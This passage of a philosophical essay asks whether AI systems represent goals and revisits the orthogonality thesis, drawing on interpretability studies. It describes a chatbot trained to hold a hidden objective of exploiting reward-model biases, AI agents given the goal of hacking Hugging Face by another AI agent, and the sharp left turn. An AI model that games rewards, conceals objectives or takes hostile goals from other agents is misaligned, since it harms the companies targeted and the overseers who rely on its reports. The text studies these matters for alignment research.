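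The researchers trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions map a route that the network hasn't yet taken. The researchers could watch this map form inside the network, and it seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When they altered the network's activity to encode a different route, they could make the network follow it. The network also did better when it had extra time to compute, as one would expect if it was planning, and it began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

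This is strong evidence that the network represents moves it has yet to make, and that these representations guide it. It is less clear whether it represents its *goal*. When the researchers changed the route, the network took the new one, but it was still trying to get boxes onto targets. To show that it had a separate state for that aim, they would have to change that state and get a network that used its old skills for something else, such as pushing every box against the north wall. Part of the plan grows backwards from the targets, which suggests that the network treats those squares as places where boxes should end up. Yet this could be built into how it searches, as the laws of arithmetic are built into a calculator. If so, the network represents the targets and a way of reaching them, but has no distinct state with the content that the boxes are to be on the targets. The explicit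 version of the requirement would then imply that it doesn't have that goal. This seems a good reason to doubt the explicit version, since the network looks ahead and makes plans that end with the boxes on the targets.

### Chocolate in the recipe

Language models offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers can teach them facts and see how they use those facts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a chatbot an unwelcome goal. Companies often train chatbots using a *reward model*, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers invented 52 biases and attributed them to reward models. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They trained the chatbot on invented documents that described all 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them,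 leaving out the other five.

The chatbot also exploited the remaining five. It had learned from documents what reward models rate highly, and from later training that it should produce what they rate highly, and it combined the two. This resembles the outcome-devaluation experiments, in which a rat combines what it learned about a lever with what it later learned about a food. If the chatbot had only picked up 47 habits, that would not explain why it exploited the other five.

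The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the chatbot, without telling them how the problem had arisen. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the chatbot but had no access to its inner workings or training data. Some of the successful auditors used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features connected with the biases of reward models.

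Those features are good evidence of represented content, but not yet of a represented goal. A chatbot that knew all about the biases and thought it wrong to exploit them would presumably have such features too. The chatbot's behaviour on the five untrained biases does point to a goal, the fairly abstract one of doing whatever reward models score highly. That is a goal held by description, much like the widower's wish for whatever garden his wife would have wanted. But the training may instead have taught the chatbot to act like the kind of assistant the documents describe, bias by bias, without caring about scores. One could test this by giving it new documents reporting that reward models no longer score chocolate highly. A chatbot that wants high scores should then stop adding chocolate.

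### Forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in a language model's preferences. They drew up some 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and asked models again and again which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first answer would look like indifference. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

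P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x is worth 1 on average and y is worth 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger language models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Probes could also use a model's internal activity to predict how highly it would rank an outcome, and they worked better in larger models. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued a human life more in some countries than in others.

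Critics doubt that language models' answers to forced-choice questions reflect anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined the related practice of giving models surveys about cultural values. The answers shifted with the format of the question, a model's views on some topics poorly predicted its views on others, and instructions meant to steer the models had erratic effects. Forced choices also give someone who thinks all lives are equally valuable no way to say so, and a slight leaning that she would disown can then look like a conviction.

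The fit in the larger models is hard to explain by chance, and the probes suggest that those networks represent something like how good an outcome is. But ranking outcomes on a questionnaire is different from being directed at bringing them about, so the experiment does not show that the models represent a goal. At most, it shows that they have *values* in the sense of standards for ranking outcomes, and only if the ranking stays the same when the questions are reworded.

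An AI agent that writes out its reasoning may state its goal there. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the AI company Hugging Face, and that another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. Investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to do it. If the words in such a transcript steer what the agent does next, they meet the explicit version just as well as the Smallville character's file does. But what an agent writes can differ from what it computes, and Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

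### What would justify saying that an AI wants something

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability research should aim to discover AI systems' propositional attitudes, such as what they believe, what they want and how probable they think things are. Such attitudes explain people's behavior well, and he expects them to be central to explaining AI too. He challenges researchers to build a *thought logging* system, which would record all of an AI's relevant attitudes as they change. A log for the chatbot with the hidden goal might record that it believes reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and that it wants a high score.

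Chalmers assesses probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning as ways of producing such a log, along with philosophers' theories of what gives a mental state its content. The experiments above are still far from producing one, because a log entry needs an attitude as well as a content. The features that the auditors found concern reward-model biases, but the same features might be active in a chatbot that believes the biases exist, one that hopes to exploit them and one that is warning a user about them. To log a state as a desire, one has to know what it does, in particular whether the system changes the world to fit the state or changes the state to fit the world.

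In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that we already have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because a description of their algorithms alone would leave out much of what they can do. He counts a state as a belief if it represents how things are, and as a desire if it represents a situation to be brought about or ranks several such situations. His main question is whether an AI could have free will, which he thinks also requires that it have alternatives to choose from and that its beliefs and desires control what it does.

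This resembles Dennett's view, but List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of desires, not as what it is to have them. He compares this to gravity, which physicists believe in because it explains so much, without concluding that it is just a way of talking. He uses an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann to answer the objection that language models contradict themselves from one user to the next. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but representing the world accurately helps with that, so the model may acquire beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

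List sets a demanding standard by defining desires as representations, but accepts weak evidence that a system meets it. On this definition, explaining a system's behaviour by a desire shows that it has one only if the explanation couldn't work without a representation. The chess program is a problem for List because "it wants to get its queen out early" predicts its moves well, although the program has no representation of that aim. List could answer that the explanation is dispensable, since a programmer who knows how the program scores its moves can predict everything the phrase predicts and more.

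His condition about control is a stricter test. He says a state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without the state, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The plans in the Sokoban network nearly pass this test, because changing a plan changes the moves. Nobody can change the chess program's supposed desire without changing something else in the program. Testing the chatbot would require suppressing whatever makes it seek high scores, then checking that the chocolate disappears from its recipes and that it still knows which recipes reward models prefer.

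Passing this test would not show that the desire is a separate item in the network, like a sentence in Fodor's desire box. List allows that the states in control may exist only at a high level of description, spread over so many small parts that no single part matters. A person's intention to vote "yes" explains why she raises her arm, even though no particular pattern of firing neurons has to be present every time she has that intention. A thought log could therefore accurately record that a system wants high scores, even if no engineer could locate that desire in the network.

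## Which goals are open to agents of which intelligence

A chatbot can aim at high scores from reward models only if it has learned that reward models exist, which a thermostat cannot do. This seems to be a problem for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal could belong to an agent of almost any level of intelligence. A thermostat presumably has some level of intelligence, however low, so the thesis, read literally, implies that something just as simple could want paperclips.

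Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allowed that some points may be empty. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations because they would take up too much memory. Having a goal may also require integrating it with the agent's decision processes, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

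The condition about integration matters because a system can store a goal without the goal affecting what it does. If someone writes "make paperclips" on a slip of paper and tapes it inside a thermostat, the device in a sense stores the goal, but the slip has no effect on the furnace.

Bostrom called these limits weak. Cannon (2012) replies in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* that at least two of them are strong, because for any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex, and innumerable others would undermine any agent that held them. He isn't sure he understands the condition about integration. Whether the limit on complexity is strong depends on how one counts goals.

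Bostrom also gives a reason for an agent to drop part of a goal it can hold. Normally an agent has reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But storing and processing a goal uses memory and computation that could serve other purposes. For example, a robot that looks after a mountain hut might have a utility function with a clause about whales. Keeping the clause loses it 0.01 units of utility a year, because it could use the memory for weather records. Each year it has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something that affects a whale, and getting this right would be worth 100 units. The clause is therefore worth only 0.001 units a year on average, so the robot does better to delete it, even by standards that include the whales. A robot with memory to spare would keep the clause. We might therefore expect less capable agents to have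 simpler goals, even where they could have had more complex ones.

### Paperclips for pay

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version that excludes goals referring to the agent's own intelligence. One of his examples relies on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent system of reasoning above a certain strength has a true statement, its Gödel statement, that it cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, but that statement would change each time the agent became more intelligent. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) also examines self-referential contradictions as a possible weakness in Bostrom's view.

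Armstrong also leaves out goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years for the agent to check. His thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

Armstrong drops the claim about unintelligent agents on the grounds that it is always possible to make an agent stupider. But past a certain point, making an agent stupider also removes its goal. A woman who lost her understanding of money, work and old age would no longer want a pension. Armstrong's informal test for having a goal has the same consequence. He says an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that makes ice cream whatever the circumstances probably has ice cream among its goals. A machine that is not intelligent enough to find the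 cream after someone moves it fails this test.

Armstrong defends the narrower thesis by listing what anyone who denies it must believe. They must believe that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world agent could have. They must also believe that a human society determined to design such an agent would fail even with a million years to do it, and that a society determined to achieve G itself would fail too, since it would count as such an agent. This is hard to believe of any particular goal, given what people have organised themselves to do. But a commenter on his online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, pointed out that a critic needs only one such goal and has a vast number of candidates to choose from.

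In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in doing this. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number, while still attending to needs such as eating. The weak form of his thesis is that, since people could do this for money, there is a possible agent that does it because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that building it involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get paperclips.

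Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals that nobody could work out how to pursue. For example, a hash function scrambles any data into a number of fixed length. However much we were paid, we couldn't make the hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as 0 as often as possible. Nor could we make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong thinks that an agent could still have an impossible goal. It could want to disprove modus ponens (the rule that if p is true, and p implies q, then q is true) within classical logic, since this amounts to looking for a contradiction in classical logic. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that intelligence won't help an agent achieve an impossible goal, since Armstrong claims only that the agent can have one.

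The recent post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that a worm with 302 neurons seems to have goals such as avoiding great heat and cold, but cannot have the goal of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job. The post concludes that this kills the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead". A reader replied that the difficulty of the concepts is part of how tractable a goal is, so Yudkowsky's thesis already allows for the worm. That seems a fair reading, but it makes tractability relative to the agent. Finding a job is tractable for most people but not for any worm, so this reading gives up the idea that *any* level of intelligence can go with that goal.

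Even a highly intelligent agent may be unable to hold some goals. Armstrong relies partly on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that has unlimited computing power and learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. As Yudkowsky and a commenter on Armstrong's draft both point out, such an agent can care only about its own sense data. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about the world, and these hypotheses describe it in such different terms that no single definition of "diamond" applies to them all. In one sense AIXI is as intelligent as an agent can be, yet without major redesign it cannot want there to be diamonds. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that for each goal, at least one possible agent has it. But it does mean that the way an agent represents the world can prevent it from having a goal, however well it reasons.

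### How many goals fit in a memory

Cannon's "innumerable purposes" are easy to count in a small world. Suppose three facts can vary: whether the lamp is on, whether the door is shut and whether the cat is in. This world has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If a goal is defined only by which states fulfil it, there are 2⁸ = 256 goals, including the two trivial ones that every state or no state fulfils.

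A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. If two agents differ only in the contents of this memory and have different goals, their memories must be in different states. So n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ goals, and an agent that could have any one of 256 goals needs at least 8 bits.

| Yes-or-no facts | Possible states of the world | Bits needed to distinguish all the goals |
|---|---|---|
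| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.1 billion |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A cheap memory card can hold a billion bits. But an agent capable of every goal about 300 yes-or-no facts would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, far more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could be capable of them all.

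No code can shorten the descriptions of most goals by much. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions with fewer than 1,014 binary digits. So under any code, fewer than one goal in a thousand has a description at least eleven digits shorter than the 1,024-digit list of which states satisfy the goal.

If there are infinitely many facts, most goals have no finite description. We can list all finite descriptions, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, and call the goals they describe G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on. We can also pick an endless series of different possible worlds w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. There is then a goal that w₁ fulfils exactly when it does not fulfil G₁, that w₂ fulfils exactly when it does not fulfil G₂, and so on. This goal differs from every goal on the list in at least one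 world. Adding it at the top of the list wouldn't help, because the same method would produce another missing goal. Mathematicians call the set of descriptions countable and the set of goals uncountable. The University of Illinois' *There are more problems than there are programs* also compares infinite sets to explain why computer programs cannot solve every problem.

Cannon is right that nearly all goals, in the mathematical sense, are beyond any given agent, humans included. But a typical goal of this kind is what we would get by tossing a coin for each of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states of the world to decide whether the agent wants it. The agent might want the lamp on when the door is shut and the cat is in, but off when the door is open and the cat is in, with no pattern across the states. Nobody has ever wanted anything like that. The goals that people care about ignore almost every fact.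 A goal that one particular fact out of 300 be true can be specified by naming that fact, which takes nine binary digits.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and of what counts as achieving it, and mentions the time and memory needed to achieve the goal as an alternative. The two measures can rank goals in opposite orders. Settling whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is a goal with a short description, but mathematicians have been trying to achieve it since the eighteenth century. Ringing a thousand random telephone numbers in a given order has a much longer description, but anyone with a telephone could do it in a week.

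However, a short description of a goal relies on knowledge that an agent may lack. "Make paperclips" has 15 characters, or 120 bits in a common code, and a thermostat has room to store that. But it lacks the knowledge that lets so few words specify the goal, such as what wire, paper and factories are and what people use clips for. An agent can describe a goal only in terms of its world-model. The important limit is therefore which concepts the agent has, and a description's length in bits is a very poor measure of that.

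### Scaling up

The commenter who raised the problem of uncountably many goals also suggested that defenders of Bostrom's thesis could avoid it by defending only an "Upscalability thesis". On this thesis, if an agent with goal G is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G is possible too. Defenders would not need to claim that every goal is possible at every level of intelligence. Goals with no description would no longer be counterexamples, because no agent has them to begin with, and neither would the worm that wants a job.

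This thesis is plausible because an agent doesn't usually lose simple concepts by becoming more intelligent. A farmer can understand what a cow is trying to do, and if she wanted only what the cow wants, she would be far better at getting it. The exceptions are the goals Armstrong excluded, such as never being able to beat a child at chess, which a much more intelligent agent would find hard to fulfil.

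The upscalability thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that an agent will *keep* its goal as it becomes more intelligent. According to a comment on *Orthogonality is expensive*, people arguing about AI often confuse these two ideas. They imagine a dumb AI with a silly goal becoming enormously more intelligent, and assume that the goal stays the same. Bostrom does give a reason for an agent to try to protect its goals, but the agent may fail, particularly if its whole picture of the world is changing.

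*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that an agent that could take on any of a wide range of goals has to learn and store information that its present goal doesn't require. If engineers want an agent for only one task, they can avoid this by training it on the reward for that task alone, as they did with the original deep Q-learning systems. Such a system learns only what helps it earn that reward. It may ignore information that would matter for some other goal, and then it has no way to recover it. So a program could become superb at one video game and still have no way of representing any goal outside the game. Whether an agent can hold a goal therefore depends on what it has learned about, not just on how intelligent it is.

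### Goals that might need too much intelligence

Some people have argued that the floor matters for safety, because an AI might need to be dangerously intelligent before it could have the goals we would like to give it. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI can steer towards something only if that thing is part of its sensory input or its world-model.
2. An AI's world-model usually becomes more complex as its intelligence increases.
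3. At some level of intelligence, an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas without its good behaviour extending with them. AI theorists call this the "sharp left turn".
4. Some goals may require a world-model so complex that any AI that has it is already past that point.
5. If so, nobody can give an AI those goals while it is still safe to work with.

The first step is close to the capacity version of the representation requirement. Suppose an AI's world-model contains only the objects in a room, and nothing that stands for a person or an intention. This AI could try to line up all the red squares, but it couldn't try to do what the person in the room intends, which is the kind of goal that people worried about AI would most like it to have.

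One objection to the fourth step is that a well-trained dog seems to want to do what its owner wants, even when it doesn't fully understand what that is, and even when it knows that disobeying would get it more food. If a dog can have this goal, an agent doesn't need human intelligence to have it.

It is hard to be sure the dog has quite this goal, though. Wanting whatever one's owner intends requires a concept of intending, just as the widower needed a concept of wanting in order to want the garden his wife would have wanted. A dog might instead want its owner to sound pleased, or want to do whatever usually follows a certain gesture. These goals require different actions when the owner makes a mistake. If she points at the wrong slipper and the dog somehow brings the right one, that would be some evidence that it cares about what she meant. A dog that only obeys gestures would still be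 useful, but a much more capable animal with the same goal might cause serious trouble.

Another reply is that people have human goals at a human level of intelligence, so an AI shouldn't need more intelligence than that to have them. This may not be reassuring, since humans could already be past the point in question. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we now use contraception.

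The best reply is to the second step. If we measure intelligence by results, an AI's world-model could grow without making it more intelligent, as long as it got no better at finding plans that work. A comment on *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar distinction. Representing "human flourishing" in a way that we would recognise takes a good deal of intelligence, but the kind used in prediction rather than in achieving goals. On Bostrom's definition, which counts prediction as part of intelligence, a retired diplomat who understands everyone's motives but can't organise a lunch is more intelligent than someone who can do neither. So a goal about people's intentions does require a minimum level of intelligence, but only in understanding people.

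A defender of the argument can answer that the two kinds don't stay separate for long. People solve problems, so a good enough model of people must contain something that solves problems. Training tends to make whatever change improves performance most, and connecting this problem-solver to the AI's own choices might improve it a lot. Sceptics point out that we all carry detailed models of our friends and relatives, and these models don't take control of us. But the worry is that training would make use of the model, not that the model would take over. How readily training does this is an empirical question that arguments about representation can't settle.

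### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor thinks the whole picture of two separate axes is wrong. According to her obliqueness thesis, agents tend to change their values as they become more intelligent, though they don't all end up with the same ones. She contrasts this with strong orthogonality on one side and, on the other, with "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her arguments include those from ontological change and from the trade-off between belief and utility, but the one that bears most directly on intelligence is about agents with limited powers of calculation:

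1. Nobody can maximise expected utility exactly in a complicated environment, because it takes far too much calculation.
2. So agents of low intelligence have beliefs and preferences that are a long way from fitting the theory of expected utility.
3. Other agents can exploit such preferences, so highly intelligent agents will tend to have preferences that fit the theory closely.
4. So it is awkward to combine low intelligence with preferences that fit the theory, or high intelligence with preferences that don't. This contradicts strong orthogonality and casts some doubt on the weak form.

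The first step is not an exaggeration. If a plan involves 20 choices with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. Others can also exploit an agent whose preferences are circular. Suppose Bruno prefers a pear to a fig, a plum to a pear and a fig to a plum, and will pay a penny for any swap he prefers. A trader can swap Bruno's fig for a pear, the pear for a plum, and the plum for the original fig, leaving him with the same fig and three pence less.

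Taylor's argument does suggest that few very intelligent agents will have preferences like Bruno's. But it concerns how an agent's preferences fit together, not what they are about. An agent that wants only paperclips, or only staples, has perfectly consistent preferences. Taylor agrees that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent, which is roughly why she rejects diagonality. So her argument may rule out some muddled sets of preferences at high levels of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out any single, clear goal.

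Taylor took the orthogonality thesis to be about computationally tractable goals. One of her readers objected, asking why an agent's goals need to be tractable at all. People often have goals they can't achieve. A mathematician can spend thirty years wanting to prove a conjecture without any idea how to do it, and there is nothing odd about her goal. People sometimes even make plans to bring an intractable goal within reach, and sometimes these plans work.

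Taylor replied that tractability was Yudkowsky's way of putting it and might be too narrow. She believes, for example, that animals below a certain level of brain complexity tend not to be social and so are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The reader then pointed out that this concerns the ability to understand a goal, not the ability to calculate how to reach it. On this point Taylor's view amounts to the capacity version of the representation requirement, which many defenders of orthogonality would accept.

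She also argues that thinking alone can change what an agent wants. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise a quantity defined by a mathematical symbol, and it estimates this quantity by logical induction. The longer it thinks, the more its estimates change, even for statements that no proof could settle, and it can't always tell in advance which statements those are. Taylor concludes that we can't separate off a part of the agent that holds its values and is unaffected by thinking.

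However, an agent that changes its estimate of what a goal requires usually still has the same goal. A chess player who studies a position and decides that she should give up her queen still wants to win. Taylor's argument is stronger where no proof could settle what a goal requires. In those cases, the agent's further thinking partly decides what it is after, rather than revealing what its goal required all along. Omar, for example, will have to decide whether two successors count as his surviving.

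Guesses differ widely about how far intelligence and values are from independent. Taylor guesses that they are about three degrees off the diagonal, while a reader guessed sixty. Taylor admits that it is unclear what question she is answering.

### Possible goals and likely ones

Several recent attacks on the orthogonality thesis are about which goals are likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This explains well why jays remember where they hid their food, but abilities that evolved for one purpose can serve others. People prove theorems about spheres in 200 dimensions with brains that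 evolved to deal with food and rivals, and some care more about the theorems than about food.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that reason alone cannot make an agent adopt a goal, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments, evolution favours those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and learning more about the world. An agent that wants to understand everything may well outlast one that wants to count grains of sand. But this is compatible with Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's theses, which are not about which agents would win a competition.

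A real ceiling, above which an agent could no longer have a certain goal, would need a different kind of argument. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that an agent might need some sort of philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every agent that has it to adopt one particular goal. In reply, Armstrong replaced "philosophical ability" with "mathematical ability" and asked why either should lead to any particular goal. The commenter had given no reason to think so, and claimed only that we don't know enough to rule it out. That claim seems right, but it gives little support for a ceiling.

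If an agent must be able to represent a goal in order to hold it, then every goal requires some minimum level of intelligence, because an agent needs the concepts for the goal and becoming more intelligent usually adds concepts. The requirement doesn't imply that any goal has a maximum level of intelligence above which agents can't hold it. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* points out that no agent meets the minimum for every goal. An agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so its world-model has to leave things out, and some concepts will be too large to fit. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a worm, though the concepts too large for a superintelligence are probably ones that we couldn't use in our goals either.

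### From having the concept to having the goal

We no longer have to speculate about how intelligent an agent must be to hold a goal like "do what this person intends", because we can look at language models. They can usually tell what someone meant by a badly worded request, explain why two friends misunderstood each other, and distinguish a promise from a prediction. Anyone who accepts this as evidence of representation should agree that these models have concepts of persons and intentions, at least in the weak sense in which the barrister's niece had the concept of a barrister. Those who think a model's words have meaning only for its readers will disagree. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it concerns how well an agent predicts the results of its actions, not whether it thinks of any of those results as what somebody meant.

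If these models are above the floor, the requirement no longer prevents them from having the goal, but being able to represent a goal doesn't mean having it. A detective can fully understand a murderer's aim without sharing it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a paperclip maximiser, which might predict very accurately what people will say and think about goodness, and use these predictions only to make more paperclips. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give an AI any particular goal, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligent part.

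A rich world-model should make it easier in one respect to give an AI the goal of doing what someone intends. Somebody would have to spell out the concept of an intention for an AI that lacks it, whereas the goal can refer to the concept if the AI already has it. The hard part is finding the right concept among millions of numbers, making the AI's choices depend on it, and not picking out a similar concept by mistake. Suppose Ines asks an assistant to clear some space on her computer and forgets to say that she wants to keep her photographs. An assistant that wants to do what she intends will leave the photographs alone. One that wants her to be satisfied when she looks at the result may delete the ones she never opens. Both assistants need a concept of Ines and her mind, and training that rewards whatever she approves of will not reliably produce the first rather than the second.
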